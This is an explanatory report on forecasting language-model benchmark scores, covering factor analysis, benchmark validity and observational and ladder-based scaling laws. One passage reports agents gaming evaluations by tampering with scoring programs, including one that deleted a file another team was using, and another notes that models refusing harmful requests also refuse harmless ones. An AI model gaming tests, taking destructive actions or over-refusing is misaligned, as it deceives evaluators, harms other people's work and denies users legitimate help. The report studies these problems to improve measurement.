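*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared factor analysis with principal component analysis on 60 models and 44 tasks. Only 13 of the models had Chatbot Arena ratings. Among those, the average of a model's factor scores had a rank correlation of .73 with its Arena rating, compared with .28 for the average of its principal components. A plain average of the raw task scores did better than either, at about .86, so the more elaborate methods would not have helped a forecaster predict Arena ratings.

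### How many factors there are

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for keeping them. Under Kaiser's rule, researchers keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it carries more variance than a single benchmark. That gives one factor in the maths and coding example. If they instead keep enough factors to explain 85% of the variance, they get two. In Horn's parallel analysis, a stricter method, they compare each eigenvalue with those from tables of random numbers of the same size, and keep only the factors whose eigenvalues are clearly larger. With fewer models, random tables produce larger eigenvalues, so a real but small factor is harder to detect.

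Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models, leaving 591. The average correlation between their twelve tests was .73, compared with .45 to .50 between ability tests in people. They had expected four groups of abilities like those in a leading theory of human intelligence, but no statistical model with those groups fitted the data. They ended up with a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. They leave open whether the general factor reflects something like intelligence or just acquired knowledge and skill.

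In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. They studied only 29 models, and their solution fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. Maimon and colleagues kept eight factors, using Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | .56 | 3 |
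| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | .73 | 2 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | not reported | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | .64 | 5 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | .79 | 1 |

The studies also used different models and tests, so the rule isn't the only reason their results differ. Still, some of the eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found are weakly supported. Nine tasks have loadings of .78 or more on their general language factor, but the highest loading on their instruction-following factor is .33. The eight factors changed little when the researchers removed 30% of the models, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. Forecasters probably shouldn't base a prediction on a factor that depends so heavily on how many factors the researchers chose to keep.

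### Model size and release date

Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a general factor might mostly measure size. Kearns tested this on 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, using 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score from its number of parameters, then subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. The remainder measures how good a model is for its size. The average rank correlation between tasks was .64 for the original scores and .48 for the remainders.

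Models that score well for their size on one task tend to score well for their size on others, so size explains only part of the correlation between scores on different tasks. One likely reason is that developers train models of the same size on very different amounts of text.

Kearns then extracted five factors from the original scores. The largest accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and size explained 47% of its variation. Kearns concludes that this factor is a proxy for size, which seems too strong because size leaves more than half of the factor's variation unexplained. Size also explained 42% of the variation in the second factor, so the link with size barely distinguishes the two.

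Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, lets size influence the factors directly and converts the scores to a scale similar to log-odds. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors carried 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But converting the scores without including size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale, rather than the correction for size, seems to have removed the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion instead raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Before naming and interpreting a factor, a forecaster should check that it still appears after this conversion.

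Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time, fitting the relation on the weakest 80% of models and predicting the scores of the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.16 with Kearns's factors, 1.47 with principal components and 3.56 with size alone. The gap between the first two was not statistically significant, and one of the 19 tasks accounted for about 70% of it. Both summaries of other scores beat size by a wide margin, which is more useful to forecasters and is the reason for putting components into a scaling law.

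Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, so Zhu used release date instead, which accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = .505). The main results come from the 96 of the 421 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. When Zhu removed the linear effect of date from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this fall runs from −5 to 33 points, so the data are compatible with no fall or a very large one. With one row per underlying model, the fall was 24 points.

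Whether to remove the effect of release date from the scores depends on the forecast. Later models have better data, better training methods and usually more compute, so removing that effect also removes real progress. Someone predicting next year's record needs that progress in the data, but someone predicting which of two models released this month will be better at coding should remove it, because a shared upward trend won't help to tell the two models apart.

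### When a factor is too small to keep but still helps

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or long tasks with tools. They include GDPval and a test of banking procedures. Zhu examined whether the four measure something the other benchmarks miss, and got different results from a test of structure and a test of prediction.

Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the 1.79 expected from random data, but the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Under the plan Zhu had fixed before the analysis, this allowed only one factor, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same one, but so did a coding benchmark and a broad-knowledge benchmark.

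The predictive test used ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small, to predict a hidden benchmark from the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, their plain average explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). It also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the gain wasn't specific to economic tasks.

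The result reversed with random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees. Their mean squared error was 0.23 and 0.18 higher, respectively, with the three factors than with the plain average. The linear result deserves more weight, because the tree methods predicted less well even from the plain average, and 96 models is a small sample for them. But the reversal suggests that the advantage of using several factors is fragile.

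The maths and coding example shows how the two tests can disagree without either being wrong. The second eigenvalue is only 0.6, so Kaiser's rule keeps one factor and doesn't count the difference between maths and coding as another. But that difference still matters for predicting a coding score. The plain average of the other three benchmarks explains 57% of the variance in Coding 2. Giving maths and coding separate weights raises this to 67%, because Coding 1 predicts Coding 2 better than either maths benchmark does.

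The predictive test is the more relevant one for forecasting, and it shows that the plain average is hard to improve on. In Zhu's study, the plain average explained 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, while the first of the three factors alone explained only 11%. A forecaster should therefore start with the average and use something more complicated only if it predicts better on models left out of the fitting.

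### Benchmarks with the same label

A forecaster might choose predictors by their labels, for example by using reasoning benchmarks to predict reasoning. Psychologists trust such labels only if tests of the same thing correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other things (discriminant validity).

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked both requirements by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each one's creators said it measured, and dropped four that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated how closely the two rankings of the models agreed.

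The capability benchmarks met the first requirement but mostly failed the second. Scores on reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with scores on knowledge benchmarks as they did with one another. Only summarisation was distinct from the other abilities. A forecaster who adds a knowledge benchmark to a reasoning benchmark may therefore learn very little, even though the two are labelled as tests of different abilities.

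Safety benchmarks often failed the first requirement. Many pairs of benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content and measuring social bias had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues note that these low correlations don't prove the benchmarks are bad, since a concept like safety may have many separate parts. But a forecast of one bias score is little help in predicting another. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so users could find a model less helpful if its refusal scores improve as forecast.

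A benchmark's label can also be misleading. BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, so a rising BBQ score may mostly reflect better reasoning.

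Pairs of benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by another model, also agreed more than pairs with different formats. Sharing a format had about twice as large an effect as sharing a concept. A forecaster who predicts one multiple-choice score from another may therefore get a high correlation that wouldn't carry over to a test with written answers. The general pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

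### Whether another score adds anything

Incremental validity is the improvement in prediction from adding a new score to the ones already in use. It depends on how much the new score overlaps with the old ones as well as on its own correlation with the outcome. With two predictors, the share of the outcome's variance that they explain together is:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two predictors' correlations with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose the first benchmark has a correlation of .6 with the outcome, so that it explains 36% of the variance alone. Three possible additions give these results:

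| Second benchmark's correlation with the outcome | Its correlation with the first benchmark | Variance explained by both |
|---|---|---|
| .5 | .8 | 36.1% |
| .5 | .3 | 47.3% |
| .3 | 0 | 45.0% |

In the first row, the second benchmark predicts the outcome fairly well alone but adds almost nothing, because it mostly repeats the first. The second benchmark in the last row is a much weaker predictor alone but adds far more. The benchmarks in Zhu's data overlap about as much on average as the pair in the first row, so most additions there will add similarly little. Facts about the models can be redundant too. When Zhu added facts such as size to the three factors, the variance explained fell from 81% to 80%.

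Maimon and colleagues scored benchmarks on how redundant they are. They removed each task in turn and measured, among other things, how well the remaining tasks predicted it. Two tests of whether a model can tell positive text from negative were highly redundant, as was HellaSwag, a commonsense test. GPQA, the set of hard science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, were among the least redundant.

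A distinctive benchmark can still be useless for forecasting, however. If a benchmark awarded points by coin flips, it would look distinctive because no other score could predict it, but it wouldn't help predict anything. To measure incremental validity, a forecaster needs data on the outcome itself, or on an earlier version of it. The forecaster can then start with the benchmark most like the outcome, since in hiring, tests that resemble the job tend to predict best. Other benchmarks can be added one at a time, and each kept only if it reduces the errors on models left out of the fitting.

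### Making scores comparable

All of these methods assume that a difference between two scores reflects a difference between the models. Part of the score difference may instead come from the harness, the software that gives a model its questions and marks the answers. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large collection of results. The average rank correlation was .74 on ten benchmarks, but only .25 on four benchmarks where a program compares a freely written answer with an exact label. HELM shows models worked examples before the questions and Desai and colleagues did not, so in their tests some models probably knew the answer but gave it in the wrong form. These figures are very rough because only three models appeared in both collections. The leaderboard that Zhu used avoids differences between harnesses because one company runs every test with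 the same one.

If a forecaster uses scores from the default effort setting for last year's models and the highest setting for this year's, part of the apparent progress will come from longer reasoning. The simplest rule is to use one setting per model, matched to the outcome being forecast. A forecast of a record score would use the highest setting for every model.

A benchmark also needs scores from enough models. Zhu required at least 60 models for each benchmark. With 30 unrelated models, a measured correlation of .5 has a 95% interval from about .17 to .73, and with 100 models it runs from about .34 to .63. The true uncertainty is usually larger, because many models are related.

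Finally, a model can raise its score by cheating during the test, a separate problem from having seen the questions in training. In early December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published the share of test runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table gives eight of the rates, and those for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

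| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A forecaster can use these rates to decide which scores to check, but can't simply subtract them from benchmark scores, because some tests offer no opportunity to cheat and a model that cheats might have solved the task without cheating. Cheating can raise scores substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of a set of hacking tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating.

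Cheating distorts a forecast most when its rate changes between model generations. Suppose last year's best model passed 50% of a benchmark's tasks but cheated on a fifth of those passes, and this year's best model also passes 50% but never cheats. A forecaster who extended the trend in published scores would predict no progress, even though the share of tasks solved without cheating rose from 40% to 50%.

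## Fitting an observational scaling law

Observational scaling laws use existing models from many developers, so researchers can study how abilities grow without paying to train their own series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method, which uses principal components as predictors.

### From scores to components

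Ruan and colleagues began with a table of scores for 77 base models on eight benchmarks. Base models have been pre-trained but not yet tuned to follow instructions. These came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trains in much the same way at different sizes, such as Meta's Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

The benchmarks were HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and six others. MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and ARC-C has school science questions. Winogrande tests common sense in English, and XWinograd does so in several languages. GSM8K has school mathematics word problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. Less than 1% of the scores were missing, and the researchers estimated them from the rest.

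Principal component analysis reduced each model's eight benchmark scores to three numbers. The first component is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variance. The second gives most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third to programming. The three together account for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmarks to equal variance first, so the benchmarks on which models differ most have the most influence on the components.

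The components approximately reproduce each benchmark score:

Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ₁S₁ + γᵢ₂S₂ + γᵢ₃S₃

Here Bᵢ is a model's score on benchmark i minus the average score of all the models on that benchmark. S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's values on the three components. The weights γ come from the component analysis and are the same for every model.

### Components and compute

Training compute would be a simpler predictor than three components, but developers differ too much in how well they use it. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. The 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 took about 3.4 × 10²³. On MMLU, BLOOM scored 31% and the Qwen model 69%.

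Within a single family the relationship is much more regular:

Sₖ ≈ νₖ + θₖ log₁₀ C

C is training compute, θₖ is how much component k rises when compute grows tenfold, and νₖ sets the family's level. Each family has its own θ and ν, which together describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. A straight line explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component within each family, but fit the other two components less closely. Many families have only three to five models, so a close fit is less impressive than it would be with 50.

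### From components to the target score

The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve from the components to the score the forecaster wants to predict. In log-odds the curve is a straight line:

log-odds(Y) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Y is the success rate on the target test. The intercept α and the weights β come from the fit, and the method's central assumption is that all model families share them. Two models with the same three component values therefore get the same predicted score, regardless of who made them or how much compute they took.

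Models can get some answers right by guessing, so the researchers allowed the curve to start above zero. They replaced Y with (Y − (1 − h))/h, where 1 − h is the lowest possible success rate, and fitted h between 0.8 and 1. In most cases the best fit was h = 1, which makes the lowest rate zero.

The formula needs only test scores, so it works for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. For a model that nobody has built, the forecaster must first predict the component values, for instance from compute, using the line fitted to that model's family. For the same step, Pimpale and colleagues use a line that predicts Chatbot Arena rating from release date.

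### Equivalent compute

The right-hand side of the formula is a single number, P, which is hard to interpret. Ruan and colleagues convert it into the amount of compute that the Llama-2 family would need to reach the same P. They fit a line through the Llama-2 models, P = w log₁₀ C + b, and solve it for C:

equivalent compute = 10^((P − b)/w)

For GSM8K with written reasoning, the fitted values are w = 2.04 and b = −5.53, with compute in units of 10²¹ FLOPs. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, has P = 0.81, calculated from its benchmark scores and the published weights. The exponent is (0.81 + 5.53)/2.04 = 3.11, so Phi-2's equivalent compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Its actual training compute was about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, so for this purpose it performs like a Llama-2 model trained with more than 50 times as much compute.

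Part of the explanation is probably that Phi-2 was trained on text written by other models. Ruan and colleagues point out that its training compute excludes the compute used to produce that text. A model trained on material close to the benchmarks would also get a misleadingly good figure, and they acknowledge that their method does not account for this.

Equivalent compute also depends on the target. For the same GSM8K problems without written reasoning, the published weights give Phi-2 an equivalent compute of about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, less than half the figure with written reasoning. An estimate of a model's equivalent Llama-2 compute is therefore incomplete unless it names the test.

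### What weak models reveal about strong ones

A simplified example with one component shows how uncertain the extrapolation can be. Suppose the fitted formula is:

log-odds(Y) = −4 + 1.2S

A model with S = 1 has log-odds of −2.8 and succeeds on 6% of tasks, while a model with S = 4 has log-odds of 0.8 and succeeds on 69%. If the true slope were 1.0 or 1.4 and the curve still passed through 6% at S = 1, the model with S = 4 would succeed on 55% or 80% of tasks, respectively.

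| Slope | S = 0 | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.2% | 5.7% | 14% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 17% | 69% |
| 1.4 | 1.5% | 5.7% | 20% | 80% |

If every model in the fit lies between S = 0 and S = 1, the forecaster can barely tell these curves apart. They are never more than 0.7 points apart in that range, but their forecasts for the strong model differ by 25 points. On a test with 200 questions, a score near 2% has a standard error of about one point from chance alone. Even with 40 models at S = 0 and independent errors, the forecaster could only just distinguish a slope of 1.2 from one of 1.4.

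A few models at S = 2 would help far more, because the curves are six points apart there. Ruan and colleagues had this problem with a set of questions in Persian. Few of the models in the fit scored above chance, and the 95% intervals for the predictions were wide.

An error in the component value matters as much as an error in the slope. If the slope of 1.2 is right but next year's model reaches S = 3.5 instead of 4, its success rate will be 55%, the same as with a slope of 1.0 and S = 4. A forecast for an unbuilt model can contain both errors.

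### Tests on models that already existed

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it on the 47 models that used no more training compute than Llama-2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs), then predicted the other 30. They computed the components from the 47 models alone, so no information about the other 30 leaked into the predictors.

Splitting models by compute only partly separates the weaker ones from the stronger ones. BLOOM was held out for prediction because it used a lot of compute, while the much stronger Phi-2 was used in the fit. Some of the predictions were therefore for models well within the range of the fitted ones, which is easier than extrapolating. The researchers partly addressed this in further trials that held out the models with the best scores on the target task.

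The researchers first tried to predict scores on four tasks that others had called "emergent", because small models fail at them almost completely and larger ones seem to improve suddenly. The tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The components predicted the stronger models' scores well, and much better than training compute did. The researchers then repeated the test while varying the share of models held out from 60% to 5%. The three components had clearly lower overall errors than compute or model size in seven of the eight combinations of task and method of splitting the models.

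The published formula for unscrambling words shows how a smooth curve can look like a jump. According to the formula, a Llama-2 model trained with 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs would succeed 1% of the time. With ten times the compute it would succeed 9% of the time, with a hundred times 44%, and with a thousand times 85%. Someone who tested only two or three of these models could easily think the ability had appeared suddenly.

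On the arithmetic tasks, many of the models in the fit were already nearly perfect under the usual split, which made prediction trivial. The researchers therefore cut the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the predictors, since it also tests arithmetic. Both changes made the test harder, and therefore better.

Some of the resulting weights, however, are hard to believe. In the formula for subtraction, a ten-point rise on XWinograd, a test of pronoun resolution in several languages, adds 3.4 to the log-odds, enough to take a model from 50% to 97%. The fit has probably put a very large weight on small differences between a few models, which could easily fail on a new model family.

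### Agents and written reasoning

Ruan and colleagues also tried to predict something harder, how well models perform as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They used instruction-tuned models and two collections of such tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. From each fit they held out the top 10% of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, even though the held-out models scored more than ten points above those in the fit.

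One or two correct predictions are encouraging but weak evidence, because a curve can pass near two points by luck. When the researchers held out the top 20% of models on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat too low. Also, GPT-4's and Claude 2's scores on standard benchmarks came mostly from their developers' publications, while the open models' scores came from common leaderboards and software. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore reflect how people ran the tests.

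The fitted weights are a plausible indication of what agents need. HumanEval had the largest weight on both collections, with MMLU close behind on AgentBench and GSM8K second on AgentBoard. But MMLU's weight was almost zero on AgentBoard, so a forecaster who fitted only one collection would have reached a conclusion about the value of general knowledge that depended on which one they chose.

The method can also forecast how much a technique will help stronger models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user shows a model worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. In self-consistency, the model does this several times, here five, and its most common answer counts. The researchers fitted a separate curve on GSM8K for each way of prompting. Their published formulas give these success rates for models equivalent to the smallest and largest Llama-2:

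| Equivalent to | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Chain of thought and self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 6% | 17% | 18% |
| Llama-2 70B | 17% | 61% | 66% |

Chain of thought adds about 10 points for the smaller model and 44 for the larger. A developer who had tried it only on small models and assumed a constant gain would have badly underestimated its effect on the larger model. The components predicted the held-out models better than compute did on all three curves. On BIG-Bench Hard, compute alone also gave reasonable predictions, perhaps because averaging over many tasks smooths out the oddities of each.

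Ruan and colleagues used three components partly because that number had best predicted the held-out models' performance in most of their experiments. Using the same models to choose the number of components and to test the method gave it a small advantage. With two components, the method still predicted better than compute did, so the main comparison doesn't depend on this choice.

A forecaster with a new benchmark can run it on a small subset of the 47 models. Ruan and colleagues searched for the combination of model families with the lowest expected prediction error, given the models' component values, which in effect favours families spread widely over the components. Twelve models chosen this way gave nearly the same curves on GSM8K as all 47. Even 16 randomly chosen models gave much worse predictions.

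### Predictions registered in advance

All of these tests used models whose results were available when the researchers designed the method, so they could have chosen a procedure that happened to suit them. To guard against this, they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on later models. By 1 September they had collected 20 later models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 72 billion.

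The formulas' predictions for the new models were reasonable, and more accurate than predictions from compute. They were weakest on GSM8K with direct answers, where Ruan and colleagues call them "a bit off". The test on new models is better evidence than the earlier tests, because nobody could adjust the formulas after seeing the new results.

The researchers waited for each new model to appear, then put its scores on the standard benchmarks into the formula to predict its other scores. This showed that the relationship between the tests had held, but it did not forecast how good the new models would be.

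Four months is also a short time, and many of the new models were direct successors of families in the original table. Llama 3.1 followed Llama 3, for example, and Qwen2 followed Qwen1.5. All 20 appeared before OpenAI's o1 and later models trained to reason at length, so the September check doesn't show whether the old weights would work for those models. The weights might give wrong predictions, because that training could raise mathematics and coding scores much more than scores on a test like HellaSwag.

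The researchers also tried three harder benchmarks: GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH, a set of competition problems. They fitted new curves and again predicted larger models' scores reasonably well. But they left out other benchmarks because no existing model scored above the guessing level on them. The method gives little help in predicting abilities that no current model has, which forecasters often want to know about.

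### The ceiling on the predictors

The component values are weighted sums of ordinary percentage scores, so they stop rising when the benchmarks saturate, and so do the forecasts. If a model scored 100% on all seven standard benchmarks in the AgentBoard formula, its predicted success rate on AgentBoard would be only 59%, and the formula would predict no higher rate for later models, however much better they were.

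This hardly mattered in 2024, when most models were far from perfect on HumanEval and MMLU. In 2026 the best models score near the maximum on most of the original benchmarks, so a forecaster has to rebuild the table with harder ones. The forecaster then has to refit the whole formula and exclude models that have no scores on the new benchmarks.

Converting the benchmark scores to log-odds before extracting components would remove the fixed ceiling, but it would magnify small errors in scores near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no fixed maximum and could serve as a single component in the formula, though this would hide a model's particular strengths.

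### Predicting a family's larger models

Developers often want to know what a larger model would score before they pay to train it. The original method can't answer this from standard scores, because the larger model has none yet. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, adapted it for this purpose. They assume that a few underlying skills determine the benchmark scores, and that each skill depends on a model's size and training text:

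θₖ = aₖ + bₖ log N + cₖ log D + dₖ (log N × log D)

Here θₖ is the model's level of skill k, N is its number of parameters and D is its number of training tokens. The coefficients b, c and d are the same for all families, but each family has its own starting level aₖ, which accounts for everything else about how the developer works, such as data quality. A weighted sum of the skills gives the log-odds of success on each benchmark, with an allowance for guessing.

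Sharing the coefficients across families makes the method practical. Estimating a separate slope for each family requires at least two models per family, and in Ruan and colleagues' trials with single families, extrapolating well usually required at least five. With shared coefficients, one small model is enough to estimate the family's starting level.

In the one-component example, suppose S rises by 1.5 in every family when compute grows tenfold. One developer's small model has S = 1 and another's has S = 0.5. With a hundred times the compute, the first developer's model should reach S = 4 and a success rate of 69%, and the second's should reach S = 3.5 and 55%. But if the first family actually gains only 1.25 per tenfold increase, its large model will also reach only S = 3.5, and a forecaster can't detect that slower gain from a single small model.

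Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families, not counting instruction-tuned versions as separate families. They held out all but the smallest model of one family at a time and predicted the scores of the held-out models. Their errors were often lower than those of simpler methods. They also predicted how well Llama 3 70B would write short programs, without using that model in the fit, and came reasonably close. For AgentBench, they had to leave out differences between families because there were too few results to estimate them without overfitting.

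### What the extra structure adds

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, kept the same equation for skills but estimated the families' starting levels differently, treating them as draws from a bell-shaped distribution in which the skills can be correlated. If families that are good at logic puzzles also tend to be good at mathematics, a family's results on puzzles help to estimate its level in mathematics. A family with few results gets an estimate closer to the average.

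They still assume that the remaining prediction errors for a model on different benchmarks are independent once its family, size and training text are known, which is doubtful. If a developer gave one model in a family extra mathematics training, that model would probably score higher than predicted on both GSM8K and MATH.

They also compared several methods on the same held-out models, which included Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual scores across the 12 benchmarks.

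| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Compute only | 14.2 points |
| Size and training tokens | 11.0 points |
| Compute and family | 4.8 points |
| Size, training tokens and family | 6.1 points |
| Sloth, best of eight versions | 5.9 points |
| Correlated family levels, four skills | 7.1 points |

Knowing a model's family cut the error by about two thirds. Adding the underlying skills didn't reduce it further on average, and the simplest method that used families did best. Its lead of 1.1 points over the best version of Sloth could be due to chance, because the two averages have standard errors of 0.5 and 0.8 points. But a forecaster wouldn't have known in advance which version of Sloth to use, and the other seven had errors between 6.7 and 11.7 points. Several researchers worked on both papers, so they had no obvious reason to make Sloth look bad.

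The average hides large differences between benchmarks. On MATH, Cai and colleagues' predictions from four skills had an error of 3.4 points, compared with 8.2 for predictions from compute and model family. On BIG-Bench Hard, the four-skill predictions had the larger error, at 11.4 points compared with 6.2. A forecaster who cares about one outcome should compare the methods on that outcome.

Another advantage of their method is that it produces a prediction interval as well as a single number. Nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the actual score. Most were fairly narrow, but those for GPQA and for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, were wide because scores on these tests don't rise steadily with model size. Most of the width came from the scatter of models around the curve, so more data would not have narrowed the intervals much.

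These intervals assume that the equation is right, but it gave strange results when the researchers used it to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. With 4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the best model for mathematics would have 70 million parameters and 9.5 trillion training tokens, while the best for common sense would have 4.5 billion parameters and only 0.15 trillion tokens.

This results from the form of the equation. When the last term is close to zero, as it is for these two skills, the optimum is to put as much compute as the limits allow into whichever input has the larger coefficient. The Hoffmann law for loss has separate diminishing returns for parameters and tokens, so its optimum balances the two. An equation can therefore predict ordinary models well and still be a poor guide to unusual ones.

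The two papers also differ on what improves mathematics. In Sloth, the skill behind the mathematics benchmarks depends mostly on model size and only slightly on the amount of training text. Cai and colleagues found that mathematical skill depended more on training text than on size. The papers define the skill differently, since the reasoning skill in Sloth also covers logic puzzles and exam questions. Still, their results favor opposite choices for a developer deciding whether to buy more data or build a larger model.

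A company can use either method on its own models, but outsiders can't apply them directly to most frontier models because developers usually don't publish a model's size or how much text it was trained on.

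## Extrapolating from training compute and smaller models

A developer can forecast a large model's scores before paying to train it, because it knows the size of its own models and how much text it trained them on. It trains a series of small models in the same way, measures how their scores improve with size and training text, and extends the curves to the large model. Observational scaling laws instead use the scores of finished models from many developers.

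Developers usually make the forecast in two steps. They predict the large model's loss from its training compute, or from its size and amount of training text, and then predict its accuracy on a test from that loss. They predict loss first because it falls very regularly as models grow, while most test scores rise less regularly.

### One forecast, step by step

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues published their fitted formulas for eight tests. They used a "ladder" of 16 small models to forecast the scores of two much larger versions of OLMo 2, an open model. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four lengths of training. One of the large models had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion and 5 trillion. Training the ladder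 took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models together.

Their main measure of loss was the task loss, which is how improbable a model finds the correct answers to the test's own questions, adjusted for the answers' length. They assumed that task loss follows the same equation as the Hoffmann law. For MMLU, the set of exam questions, the fit gave:

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

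For the smaller of the two OLMo models, N is 6.9 billion parameters and D is 3.95 trillion tokens, so the predicted loss is 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.75.

The second step uses an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Fitting the formula to MMLU gave a = −0.74, b = 1, k = 4.83 and L₀ = 0.62. At a very high loss, the formula gives an accuracy of 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The accuracy is 52% at a loss of 0.75 and approaches 100% as the loss falls further.

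| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the ladder | 190 million | 3.8 billion | 1.43 | 27% |
| Largest in the ladder | 1.3 billion | 256 billion | 0.94 | 39% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6.9 billion | 3.95 trillion | 0.75 | 52% |

The model's actual accuracy was about 49%. Bhagia and colleagues' own forecast was only 0.6 points off because they used unrounded coefficients. Changing the exponent from 0.23 to 0.226, which rounds to the same value, is enough to lower the forecast by 1.6 points. Rounding matters this much because the target model is so much larger than the models used in the fit.

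### Early tests of the method

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the method on other developers' models, covering 36 sizes and 11 architectures. The researchers estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, fitted S-shaped curves to the weaker models' scores and used them to predict the stronger models' scores. For average scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, the typical error was 6 points when forecasts extended to ten times the compute of the models used in the fit. Individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but a few, especially multiple-choice tasks, had far larger ones. The method also required earlier models to have made some progress.

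Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, removed the differences between developers by training 104 models themselves, with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on three collections of text. They predicted the loss of two large models to within 0.7%, using runs that took 300 times less compute. For the second step they used an exponential curve:

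error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ come from the fit. The fit used 20 times less compute than the 6.9-billion-parameter model needed, and it predicted that model's average error rate over 17 tasks almost exactly. This was partly luck, since leaving one medium-sized model out of the fit made the forecast wrong by more than 10% of the true error rate.

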